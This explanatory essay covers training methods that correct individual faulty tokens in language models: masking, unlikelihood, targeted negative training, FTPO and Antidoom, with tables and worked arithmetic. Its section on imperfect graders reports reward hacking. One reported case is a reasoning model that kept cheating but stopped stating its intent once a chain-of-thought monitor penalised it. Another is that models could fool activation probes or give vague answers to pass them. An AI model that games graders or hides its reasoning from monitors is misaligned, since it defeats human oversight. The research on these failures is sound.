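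Cao and colleagues tested both versions of the signal with Qwen3-8B. One version gives each token its own share of the credit or penalty, and the other gives all the tokens in a sentence the same share. The overall score is 100 if every note has the right influence, and each step of error halves a response's score. Lower is better for the other two measures.

| Unit | Signal | Overall score | Too much influence | Too little influence |
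|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Size of d only | 76.6 | 13.7 | 11.7 |
| Sentence | Size and sign | 78.2 | 13.0 | 10.5 |
| Token | Size of d only | 74.7 | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| Token | Size and sign | 79.5 | 15.0 | 6.8 |

Token-level grading was the best option with the better signal but the worst with the poorer one, probably because spreading credit over a sentence dilutes mistakes about individual tokens. Sentence-level grading also captured most of the benefit over ordinary GRPO, which scored 67.6. The best setting kept a quarter of each advantage spread evenly over the response, which seems sensible because the localisation was imperfect. In a check by hand, sentences unrelated to the notes in question still received about 25% of the credit.

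### Training against an imperfect grader

Random grading errors mostly add noise, which averages out over many samples. Systematic errors are more dangerous because training reinforces anything that raises the grader's score. A model trained against a word list can learn to use insults that aren't on the list. A model trained against an entity probe can stop giving names and dates, since a vague response contains nothing for the probe to flag.

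In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model, a network that scores responses, as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against one of the small ones, the score from the small model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a reasoning model when a monitor detected an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. After enough training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote down the intention, which removed the passage that a reader could have marked.

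Training can also make a probe less reliable, because it changes the weights that produce the activations the probe reads. The model could learn to produce the same false statement with activations that the probe doesn't recognise. This is a risk for methods such as RLFR, which use probe scores as rewards. One remedy is to run each new response through a frozen copy of the original model and apply the probe there, so the model in training can affect the score only through what it writes. Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that this is practical, because their probes typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC on text from other models. However, the probe would still miss the kinds of errors it missed before, and a vague response would still pass.

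Developers can also limit how far training moves the model from its original behaviour, stop training before real quality falls, or add newly labelled responses to the grader's training data. To tell whether quality is falling, they need a grader that plays no part in training. *MEMCALIB* includes a similar check. Its main evaluation used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, which matched a human annotator on 96.7% of 150 ratings. Cao and colleagues then had Qwen3.8-Max regrade the Qwen3-8B results. Their method still came first, and the ranking of all eight methods by overall score was nearly the same (correlation 0.976).

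A stable ranking across both judges makes it less likely that the method won by exploiting one judge's peculiarities. But it would not reveal an error that both judges share and that inflates every method's score. Developers therefore also need people to read some of the responses, especially those the training grader scores highest.

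## How can training change only the marked tokens?

Once a grader has marked the faulty tokens, a developer has to choose a loss that treats them differently from the rest of the response. The main options are to ignore each marked token, penalise it, or train the model towards a complete new set of probabilities at that position.

Suppose a model is about to finish the sentence "Your plan sounds" and gives "idiotic" a probability of 0.6, "risky" 0.3 and "costly" 0.1. The grader has marked "idiotic" as bad. "Risky" is three times as likely as "costly", and the grader has not objected to that, so a precise repair would keep this ratio.

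### Leaving the token out of the loss

Supervised fine-tuning normally adds up −ln p over every token of the supplied response, where p is the probability that the model gives the token. Loss masking drops the marked tokens from the sum:

loss = −Σ (1 − mₜ) × ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 1 for a marked token and 0 for any other. If "idiotic" occurs in the training text, ordinary fine-tuning raises its probability. With masking, the token's term in the loss is zero, so its probability stays at about 0.6. Like the filtering that Rathi and Radford tested, masking can keep a model from learning a token but doesn't undo earlier learning.

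Training also normally masks text that the model didn't write. An agent's transcript mixes the model's own tokens with tool output, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, says that tool output must stay out of the loss because the model had no control over it. In Cursor's example, training would mask the message "Tool not found" but not the faulty call before it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes masking a special marker token so that the model learns to respond to the marker without learning to write it.

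A masked token can still become less likely as a side effect. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on facts about fictitious authors and masked the authors' names. Before training, 57.5% of its answers contained a name, mostly copied from the question. Afterwards 4.1% did, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is probably because training made other words, such as "she" or "critics", more likely in places where a name could have stood, and the probabilities at each position have to add up to 1. A developer can't count on this effect, because it depends on the rest of the training text.

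Masking also leaves the bad token in the context of everything after it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, replaced about 10% of the words in a pretraining text with plausible wrong ones, which made the models worse at predicting clean text. Masking the wrong words repaired none of the damage, even though their positions were known exactly. Labelling them as unreliable in the input repaired about 40%, since the model could then rely less on them when predicting later words. The experiment measured general prediction, not how often the models wrote the wrong words. But it suggests that if a fine-tuning example contains an invented date, masking the date may not be enough, because the sentences that follow still train the model to continue from it.

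### Penalising the token

Negative likelihood is ordinary fine-tuning with the sign reversed. At the marked position, its loss is:

loss = ln p(bad)

Reinforcement learning with an advantage of −1 gives the same push. The main alternative is unlikelihood:

loss = −ln(1 − p(bad))

This loss is large when p(bad) is close to 1 and reaches zero when the token has no probability left.

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced unlikelihood training to stop models from repeating themselves. When the standard model always chose the most probable next word, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. At each position, unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every word that has already appeared, except the correct next word, whose probability it raises as usual.

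Both penalties change the raw scores of all the tokens at the marked position, not only that of the bad one:

| Loss | Change for the bad token | Change for another token v |
|---|---|---|
| Negative likelihood | −(1 − p(bad)) | +p(v) |
| Unlikelihood | −p(bad) | +p(v) × p(bad) / (1 − p(bad)) |

Unlikelihood changes each raw score by p(bad) / (1 − p(bad)) times as much as negative likelihood does, so from any given starting point the two losses push in the same direction but with different strength. In the banned phrase "at the end of the day", "day" has a probability of 0.98, so negative likelihood changes its raw score by only −0.02 and unlikelihood changes it by −0.98. Unlikelihood is therefore much better suited to the last word of a set phrase or the later digits of a memorised number. Negative likelihood pushes hardest when the bad token is already very unlikely. At a probability of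 0.01, it changes the token's score by −0.99, while unlikelihood changes it by −0.01.

In the example, one unlikelihood step of size 1 changes the raw score of "idiotic" by −0.6, that of "risky" by +0.45 and that of "costly" by +0.15. Changing a raw score by some amount multiplies the token's probability by e to the power of that amount, before the program rescales the results to add up to 1:

- idiotic: 0.6 × e^−0.6 = 0.329, which becomes 0.36
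- risky: 0.3 × e^0.45 = 0.470, which becomes 0.51
- costly: 0.1 × e^0.15 = 0.116, which becomes 0.13

The ratio of "risky" to "costly" has risen from 3 to about 4 because the penalty adds more to the score of the token that was already more likely. The ratio would have stayed at 3 only if the penalty had added the same amount to both scores. The ratio keeps rising as long as "idiotic" has any probability left, reaching about 5 after the second step and 5.9 after the third.

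Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, see this as an advantage, because the probability goes to alternatives that were already plausible under the model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) is more critical. It describes a "squeezing effect" in which most of the probability goes to the single most likely alternative, and the effect is worst when the penalised token was already unlikely. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, prove that a stronger penalty in a single step never spreads the remaining probability more evenly. In the example, three steps of negative likelihood lower the probability of "idiotic" to 0.07 and raise the ratio to 8.4. A fourth step raises the ratio to about 17 and leaves "costly", which no one marked, at 0.05, half its original probability.

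The drift is harmless if the developer knows the right word. Suppose "risky" is the correction and training raises its probability in the same step, as Welleck and colleagues did with the correct next word. The probabilities become 0.15, 0.77 and 0.09, and the developer wanted the roughly 9 to 1 ratio between the last two. But a grader that only marks faults doesn't supply a correction.

Unlikelihood can also affect harmless text that resembles the marked text. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues continued a model's pretraining on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit posts that a toxicity filter had rejected. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 17.1 on harmless Reddit posts with masking and 17.9 with unlikelihood. The two methods did equally well on general web text. The researchers applied unlikelihood only to the most clearly toxic sentences,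 because extending it to doubtful ones made the model slightly worse. Masking is the safer choice when the grader is unreliable, since masking a token by mistake loses one training example, while penalising it by mistake makes the model less likely to produce it.

### Giving the model a complete target

Neither penalty specifies what the probabilities should be once the bad token is gone. Targeted Negative Training, the method of Zhang and colleagues, does. Its target q at a marked position is the smallest possible repair, as defined earlier, with p₀ for the original model's probabilities:

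q(v) = p₀(v) / (1 − p₀(bad)), and q(bad) = 0

In the example, the target is 0 for "idiotic", 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 for "risky" and 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 for "costly", which keeps the ratio of "risky" to "costly" at 3 to 1. At every unmarked position, the target is p₀.

The loss measures how far the model in training is from these targets. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and adds it up over all positions:

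KL(a ‖ b) = Σ a(v) × ln [a(v) / b(v)]

The developer has the original model write responses and marks the faults in them. At each training step, a frozen copy of the original and the model in training both process the same text. The program builds the targets from the frozen copy and updates only the model in training. The frozen copy takes up extra memory and computing time during training, but it isn't needed to run the finished model.

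If the loss is KL(q ‖ p), known as the forward divergence, each raw score changes by the target probability minus the current one. The first step therefore changes the scores of "idiotic", "risky" and "costly" by −0.6, +0.45 and +0.15, as unlikelihood does. The methods differ from the second step on, because unlikelihood keeps adding more to "risky" than to "costly", whereas the fixed target limits both. The table gives the probabilities of the three words when each step has size 1 and acts directly on the raw scores.

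| Loss | After one step | After three steps | "Risky" to "costly" after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Negative likelihood | 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 | 0.07, 0.83, 0.10 | 8.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.36, 0.51, 0.13 | 0.17, 0.71, 0.12 | 5.9 |
| Targeted, forward | 0.36, 0.51, 0.13 | 0.18, 0.67, 0.15 | 4.6 |

The ratio also drifts under the targeted loss, but it peaks at the third step and then returns towards 3 as the probabilities approach their target. A developer who stops training very early would therefore gain little from the target at this position.

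The divergence can also be computed in reverse, as KL(p ‖ q). This reverse divergence would be infinite if a target probability were exactly zero, so Zhang and colleagues add 0.000001 to every target probability. It penalizes small leftover probabilities much more heavily than the forward divergence does. If "idiotic" still has a probability of 0.01 and the other two are in the right ratio, the forward loss is 0.010 and the reverse loss is 0.082.

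All positions share the same weights, so penalising a marked token can also change the model's predictions at unmarked positions. Training therefore has to keep those predictions close to the original model's. Deng and colleagues estimate how much penalising a token harms correct answers by comparing the model's activations at that token with its activations in the correct answers. In their example about prime numbers, the most harmful tokens to penalise included "odd" and "prime".

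A marked token's probability goes to whatever the original model would otherwise have written, good or bad. If "costly" were also an insult but the grader had missed it, the targeted method would raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.25. A second round of marking can correct this. Removing "idiotic" and "costly" in separate rounds, in either order, gives the same target as removing both at once. Final Token Preference Optimization, a more recent method for banned phrases, instead compares the bad token with chosen alternatives.

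### What a local correction leaves alone

A bad token is often more likely after some openings than after others. Suppose a model begins half its responses with opening A and half with opening B, and a violation follows A in 80% of cases and B in 10%. One possible repair is to make the model match the distribution of its own clean responses, meaning those without a violation. Clean responses that begin with A make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 of all responses, and clean responses that begin with B make up 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The new probability of A is therefore 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18.

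Targeted Negative Training leaves the probability of A at 0.5, because the opening is not a marked token and its target is therefore the original probability. Only the later token changes, so every response that begins with A must then use one of the continuations that the model previously produced in 20% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues give both rules. They define a minimal update as the distribution closest to the original, in reverse KL divergence, among those that never produce an unwanted output. Applied to whole responses, that definition gives 0.18. Their training method applies the same formula separately at each position, which gives 0.5. The two agree only when every acceptable token is equally likely to lead to a clean response. Measured over whole responses, the local repair diverges more from the original (0.86) than discarding the responses with violations does (0.60), because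 it has to change what follows A so much.

Local correction is the better choice when the opening of a response is worth keeping. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on detoxified text made models worse at predicting text that mentions minority groups, probably because such mentions often occur near insults. Local correction removes the insults without making the mentions rarer, as discarding toxic responses would.

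However, it is better to discard the responses if nothing good can follow the opening. Suppose A is "You can call Dana on" and B is "You can call the office on". If training blocked only Dana's private number, half the responses would still begin with A and need some other number, which the model might invent. It would be better for the model to choose B more often.

A developer can do this one token at a time by multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the response will stay clean after it, then rescaling. The products are 0.5 × 0.2 for A and 0.5 × 0.9 for B, as before. In *DIRECTOR*, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a second output that estimates this chance for all possible next tokens at once. They trained the second output on labelled examples and combined it with the first as the model wrote, so they needed no negative loss on the language model's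 own probabilities. A separate classifier judged 90% of the model's replies to toxic comments safe, up from 61% for the original model, and the new model wrote almost as fast.

### Measuring the side effects

A model that produces only nonsense would pass a check that the bad token is gone, so we also need to measure how far the new model has moved from the original, or reference, model. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) gives the usual formula for this distance at one position, the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities.

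At a marked position, some distance from the original is unavoidable, because even the perfect repair of the example, with probabilities 0, 0.75 and 0.25, lies ln 2.5, or about 0.92, away. Measuring the distance from the target makes more sense there. If "idiotic" is gone but the ratio has drifted to 5.9, that distance is only 0.03. If all the probability has gone to "risky", it is 0.29. The drift in the ratio is a fairly small side effect at any one position.

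Small changes at unmarked tokens can easily add up to more than the change at the marked token. The divergence over a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at its positions. If a response has 294 harmless tokens and the model has moved by 0.01 at each, the total is 2.9, about three times the unavoidable change at the marked token. A developer should therefore report the divergence at marked and unmarked positions separately.

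It also matters at which positions the change is measured. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) measured how far fine-tuning had moved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only at the first token of the answer and over the ten highest raw scores. That may be adequate for one-word answers, but in a long response it would miss almost all the damage a local correction could do.

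### Experiments with Targeted Negative Training

Zhang and colleagues compared the losses on two tasks with T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model. In the first task, the model summarised news articles from the XSUM collection. A program flagged any name or other entity in the summary that it couldn't find in the article, and 21% of the original summaries contained at least one. In the second, the model replied to online comments from the Civil Comments collection, and a toxicity classifier marked insults in 8.2% of its replies.

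They measured side effects by comparing each new model's outputs with the original model's using BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share and is 100 when the texts are identical. They varied the weight of the penalty over eight orders of magnitude and recorded the highest BLEU that any setting achieved at each level of reduction in the fault. On summaries, the area under the resulting curve was 55.5 for the targeted losses and 44.6 for the older ones. On replies, it was 73.9 for the targeted losses and 32.9 for the older ones. The comparison slightly favours the targeted losses, because it used the best of five targeted versions but the best of only two older ones.

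The results for replies also show which part of the method helped. All the models below removed at least 75% of the toxicity. At each unmarked position, "original token" training raised the probability of the token that the original model had written, while "full distribution" training held the probabilities of all tokens to the original model's.

| Loss on marked tokens | Target at other positions | BLEU | Toxic replies | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
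|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative likelihood | Original token | 13.6 | 1.8% | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | Original token | 37.1 | 1.7% | 23 | 1,122 |
| Targeted, reverse | Original token | 39.2 | 1.9% | 23 | 1 |
| Targeted, reverse | Full distribution | 60.2 | 1.0% | 21 | 3 |

Replacing unlikelihood with the targeted loss on marked tokens hardly changed the similarity to the original, but almost eliminated the stray question marks. Most of the gain in similarity came from holding the other positions to their full distributions. This fits the arithmetic of the previous section, because few positions are marked and so most of the side effects occur at the others.

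The disfluencies were easy to spot. The original model wrote "I'm not a troll", the model trained with unlikelihood wrote "I'm not a ?? inbot", and a targeted version wrote "I'm not a joker". After training with negative likelihood, one summary about an airline ended in a long string of "the". Negative likelihood raised the number of such repeats in the summaries from 76 to 1,297. When Zhang and colleagues left out the training on unmarked tokens, both older losses made the model produce gibberish within a few steps.

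On summaries, the targeted losses did not keep outputs more similar to the originals at the strongest level of correction. With at least 75% of hallucinations removed, unlikelihood had a BLEU of 50.3 and a targeted loss had 49.2, though the targeted loss produced far fewer stray question marks (67 against 324). Both did much better than filtering out whole examples. Fine-tuning only on summaries without a detected hallucination lowered the hallucination rate from 21% to only 14%, and it changed the outputs more (BLEU 48.0).

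With PaLM-2 1B, a model of 1 billion parameters, the targeted losses were better only until they had removed half of the hallucinations, and they had difficulty removing more. The older losses could remove more, and kept more similarity at those levels, but again produced many more disfluencies. A developer who wants to remove nearly every instance of a fault might therefore need a stronger penalty than the most conservative targeted version. Of the versions tested, those with the forward divergence on marked tokens made the smallest changes and removed the fewest hallucinations, as expected, since that divergence penalizes small remainders only lightly.

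All these results depend on automatic labels. The program that flagged hallucinations for training also measured them afterwards, so a model could improve its score by naming fewer things. In the airline example, the original summary mentioned flights between "the UK and the Republic of Ireland", and a targeted version wrote "the two countries", which removes the flagged name but makes the summary less informative.

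### Tests on larger models

More recent experiments on larger models have mostly tested related penalties rather than the complete targeted method. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B only on their own wrong solutions to mathematics problems and penalised every token in them. The models improved rather than degenerating. On a standard test, Qwen3-4B solved 94.0% of problems at the first attempt, about the same as when it was trained with GRPO, which also rewards correct solutions.

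The contrast with T5-base probably has several causes. Zhu and colleagues' loss changes a bad token's raw score less than negative likelihood does. The change is −p × (1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so it shrinks as the token becomes unlikely. Their models also wrote new solutions throughout training, so the penalty applied to mistakes they were still making. But because the penalty covered entire solutions, the result provides little evidence about how precisely a developer can remove one marked phrase.

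Researchers have not settled how strongly to penalise tokens that the model is confident about. Yeo and colleagues took wrong solutions by Qwen3-4B-Base and had the model continue them from earlier points. It reached the right answer in 16% of attempts that started where it had been uncertain, and in 7% of those that started where it had been confident. They therefore concentrated the penalty on confident tokens in wrong solutions, and the reward on uncertain tokens in correct ones. This method averaged 31.0% accuracy across six mathematics tests, compared with 24.5% for GRPO. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the averages were 34.0% and 26.8%. The gains were much smaller for models that had already been trained extensively in reasoning, at about 2 points for Qwen3-4B.

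*Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) does roughly the opposite. It compares a token's probability under the ordinary prompt with its probability under a prompt that encourages flawed reasoning, and penalises the token only if the flawed prompt made it more likely. This spares ordinary grammatical words. The loss also limits the penalty on high-probability tokens, so most of the correction goes to tokens of low or moderate probability. That seems sensible where high-probability tokens are usually grammatical, but it would work poorly on a memorised phone number, because the model gives each digit a probability close to 1.

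Training on the unmarked tokens can also harm diffusion language models, which fill in and revise tokens in any order. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, put random wrong tokens into text and trained such models to restore the right ones. They got the best revisions by applying the loss only to the blanks and the wrong tokens. When they also trained the model to reproduce the correct tokens around them, further rounds of revision stopped helping. Their method worked better than standard fine-tuning at several sizes up to 16 billion parameters, although at 8 billion it didn't improve on the original model at writing from scratch. It also needs the right token for every wrong one, which is easy to supply when the experimenter inserted the error but not when a grader has only marked a fault.

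## Can banned formats and verbal habits be corrected token by token?

Banned formats and overused phrases are the clearest cases for local correction, because a rule can find them and another acceptable token usually exists at the same position. A model about to write a semicolon can write a full stop instead, and one about to name a heroine Elara can use almost any other name. By contrast, Dana's private number had only one correct replacement, and the car dealer's response contained nothing to replace.

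Users can often prevent these faults by asking the model to avoid them. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, told twelve models to write essays without markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bullet points and bold type. Eleven used none and the twelfth almost none. Em dashes were harder to eliminate. When Freeburg forbade them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped using them, but GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 per 1,000 words, down from 11.51 without any instruction. The average in eight published essays by human writers was 3.23. Training is mainly useful for models that ignore such instructions, and for habits that users shouldn't have to list in every prompt. Cursor, for example, used hints about style when training Composer 2.5.

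### Finding the overused words

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the passage needs. One heroine called Elara is fine, and the fault shows only when many uses are counted. The same was true of the job applicants, but here every instance is a token that the model could have replaced. A developer can therefore measure the pattern once over many responses, list the overused words, and correct them wherever they appear.

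In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) automated this process. They had Google's Gemma 3 12B write 2,000 stories and divided the frequency of each word and short phrase by its frequency in human text. "Elara" was 85,513 times as common in the stories, partly because the name is so rare in human text. "Heart hammered ribs", a phrase with its small words removed, was 1,192 times as common. They listed only words that appeared in responses to at least three prompts, to keep out character names from a single story. Models share many of these habits, and "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of 67 models.

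### From a banned phrase to a training example

The crudest way to enforce such a list is to block the first token of every phrase on it. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "catatonic" also blocks every other word that begins with the token "cat". With 8,000 patterns banned this way, the quality of Gemma's stories fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

Paech and colleagues' sampler, a program that controls how the model draws its tokens, waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared. It then deletes the phrase, lowers the probability of its first token and draws again. The strength of the ban is adjustable, and a weak ban lets a word through when there is no good alternative. Suppose a user asks for an essay on weaving, and a weak ban lowers the probability of "tapestry" from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next most likely word, "mural", has a probability of only 0.0005. If the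 sampler ignores any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, it excludes "mural" and chooses "tapestry" anyway.

The sampler at full strength removed every banned pattern without lowering the quality of the stories, but going back so often cut the speed of writing by 69% to 96%. However, each time it goes back, it also produces a training example for Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which builds the ban into the model's weights. An example has three parts:

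1. the prompt and the response up to the banned phrase, such as "Once upon a time, Princess"
2. the rejected token, which is the first token of the phrase, here "Elara"
3. a set of alternatives that the model also considered plausible, such as "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde"

One published configuration requires each example to have at least four alternative tokens, which excludes positions where the model has little choice, such as the digits of a phone number.

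FTPO rejects the first token of a phrase even if it is harmless by itself, such as "at" in "at the end of the day", so the correction acts before the rest of the phrase becomes almost certain.

### The loss and what holds the other tokens in place

The loss has three parts. The first compares raw scores. If the gap is an alternative's raw score minus that of the rejected token, each alternative contributes:

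weight × ln(1 + e^(2 − gap)), where weight = (2 − gap) / 2, kept between 0 and 1

The program adds up these contributions and divides by the sum of the weights. An alternative has full weight while the rejected token is more likely. Its weight reaches zero at a gap of 2, when it is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the rejected token, and training then stops raising its probability.

The second part ties the rejected token and its alternatives to their original raw scores. These scores can move by up to 0.5 without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the square of the distance. The third part does the same for every other token in the vocabulary, with eight times the weight and no penalty-free range. When Paech and colleagues raised the margin from 2 to 16, the model ended up repeating single words. When they removed the second part of the loss, the quality of its writing fell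 by 71%.

In the earlier example, "idiotic" had a probability of 0.6, "risky" 0.3 and "costly" 0.1. If "idiotic" is the rejected token, three FTPO steps of size 1 using only the first part of the loss change these to about 0.04, 0.54 and 0.43, and the updates then stop. Unlikelihood raised the ratio of "risky" to "costly", but FTPO lowers it from 3 to about 1.3 because the weaker alternative keeps its full weight for longer. The goal in correcting a verbal habit is variety, and keeping the ratio at 3 would pass most of the probability to the second most likely token. However, FTPO may also promote mediocre alternatives, so the quality of the correction depends heavily on how strictly the sampler selects them.

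All three parts of FTPO's loss apply only at the marked position, so unlike Zhang and colleagues' method, it has no term that keeps the model's predictions steady at the unmarked positions. Instead, Paech and colleagues limited the damage by training only Gemma's last five layers and its output layer, and by stopping once the alternatives beat the rejected token in 85% of comparisons.

### The comparison with DPO

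Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used method of training on pairs in which one response is better than the other. With c for the chosen response, r for the rejected one and p₀ for the original model's probabilities, its loss is:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(c) / p₀(c)) − ln(p(r) / p₀(r))])

The DPO loss falls as the probability of the chosen response, relative to that of the rejected one, rises from its starting value. β controls how soon the training eases off. DPO normally compares whole responses, but Paech and colleagues ran it on the same single-token examples as FTPO, with one alternative at a time. Their experiment therefore compares two token-level methods and doesn't show what either would gain over response-level grading.

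In the table, "removed" is the drop in how often banned patterns appeared. GPT-5 graded the quality of short stories, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded stories of about 30,000 tokens. Word variety is scaled so that the original model scores 100, and the last column shows scores on a school mathematics test.

| Training | Patterns on the list | Removed | Short stories | Long stories | Word variety | Mathematics |
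|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 87.6% |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 88.0% |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 88.9% |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 84.7% |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 86.1% |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 86.4% |

FTPO did better on every measure at every list size. Its largest losses were about 4 points on long stories and 3 on MMLU (a general-knowledge exam), both with the shortest list. Neither loss appeared with the longest list, so they may be noise.

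The formulas suggest why DPO did so much more damage. For two single tokens in the same context, its loss depends only on how far the gap between their raw scores has widened. With β at 0.1, the value used here, the push to widen the gap still has more than half its initial strength after the gap has grown by 10, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 22,000. FTPO would have stopped widening the gap long before that. DPO's loss also has no term that keeps the scores of other tokens near their original values.

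DPO harms quality much less at a higher β. In a separate test with 1,000 banned patterns and β set to 1.0, DPO lowered quality by less than 1%, but it removed only 75% of the patterns, while FTPO removed 94%. FTPO's advantage is therefore smaller than it appears in the table, but still considerable.

FTPO also worked on Mistral Small, where it removed 89% of the patterns on a list of 1,000 and quality rose slightly. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so Paech and colleagues could train only its output layer, which removed 66%. They call for human readers to check the quality scores because language models produced all of them.

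### The token that starts a loop

The same method can correct a fault that isn't a matter of taste. Small reasoning models sometimes repeat a passage, often one that begins "Wait, let me reconsider", until they run out of space. Liquid AI, which develops small models, published a fix called Antidoom in July 2026 and describes it in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*. A program looks for passages that repeat at least four times and cover at least 60 characters. It rejects the first token of the first repeat and collects up to 20 alternatives from the model's own predictions.

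The rejected token here is a deciding token. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, so a correction inside the loop would come too late. The rejected token is usually an ordinary word. The most common was "the", at 11% of cases, followed by "So" and "Alternatively". The program limits how many examples reject the same word, because a model that avoids "Wait" or "So" everywhere reasons less well.

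On difficult mathematics and programming prompts, loops fell from 10.2% of responses to 1.4% in an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B. The company is reporting on its own model, in an account written by Paech, but Antidoom also worked on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. With that model always choosing its most probable token, loops fell from 22.9% to 1%. Benchmark scores rose for both models. Liquid AI attributes the gains entirely to the reduction in loops, since the training examples contain no new mathematics or code. The result is good evidence that a few tokens can cause a failure that goes on for thousands of tokens.

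### OpenAI's goblins

A fault can be a single word and still have a cause that correcting the word would not fix. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models developed a habit of comparing things to goblins and gremlins. One model told a user that "ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

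After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

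OpenAI then compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for encouraging the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with these words. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without the instructions. The habit could also reinforce itself, because the company reused its models' responses for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

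In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. Filtering doesn't always work (removing bold type from training data has failed to change a model's formatting), but in this case OpenAI had also found the reward. The fix came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI therefore instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

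Judging by the results for Gemma, token-level training alone could probably have removed most of the goblins from a finished model. For GPT-5.5, that might have been a better patch than the instruction, which takes up space in every prompt and which users can remove. But it would have left the reward in place, so the next round of reinforcement learning would have favoured creature words again. Goblins in the fine-tuning examples would also have carried the habit into later models.

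The list of banned words would also have been too short. Another phrase that users reported, "Tragic little digital swamp creature", contains none of the six creatures that OpenAI identified. The reward encouraged a kind of joke, and the model may have started the joke several tokens before it named an animal. Once it has written "filthy little", few of the likely continuations avoid the habit.

### Where the banned wording goes

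Displacement is the return of a fault in another wording or place after training has removed the marked form. Whether a replacement counts as displacement depends on what was wrong with the original. Replacing a banned semicolon with a full stop is a success. Replacing bullet points with numbered lines is displacement if the user wanted no lists, and a reader tired of "shimmered" gains little if every lake now "glimmered".

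Few studies have measured displacement after token-level training. Paech and colleagues counted the banned patterns and measured the variety of the vocabulary, but did not count near-synonyms of the banned words. It is mildly reassuring that variety stayed within about 5% of the original, and that the trained Gemma's list of overused words was closer to that of human authors than any other model's list was. However, new overused phrases emerge once the old ones are gone, so their program draws up its list a second time from text written under the first ban. They also cite earlier machine translation research in which models got around bans by using small spelling changes and related word forms.

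Liquid AI observed displacement more directly. After one round of Antidoom, other tokens could start loops elsewhere, so a second round helped. Training too long in a single round often created new loops.

Experiments without training give a rough idea of what to expect. *Don't Say It!* (2026) has language models play Taboo, in which players describe a word without saying it, and blocks every form of the forbidden words. The models have to use synonyms and descriptions instead. That is the point of the game, but it would be a failure if the objection were to the idea rather than the word. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models told not to mention a concept never used the word, but their text was still slightly closer in meaning to the concept (by 0.23 standard deviations) than text from prompts that didn't involve it. In Freeburg's results, em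 dashes became rarer or stayed about as common when markdown disappeared, so there is little sign of one format replacing another.

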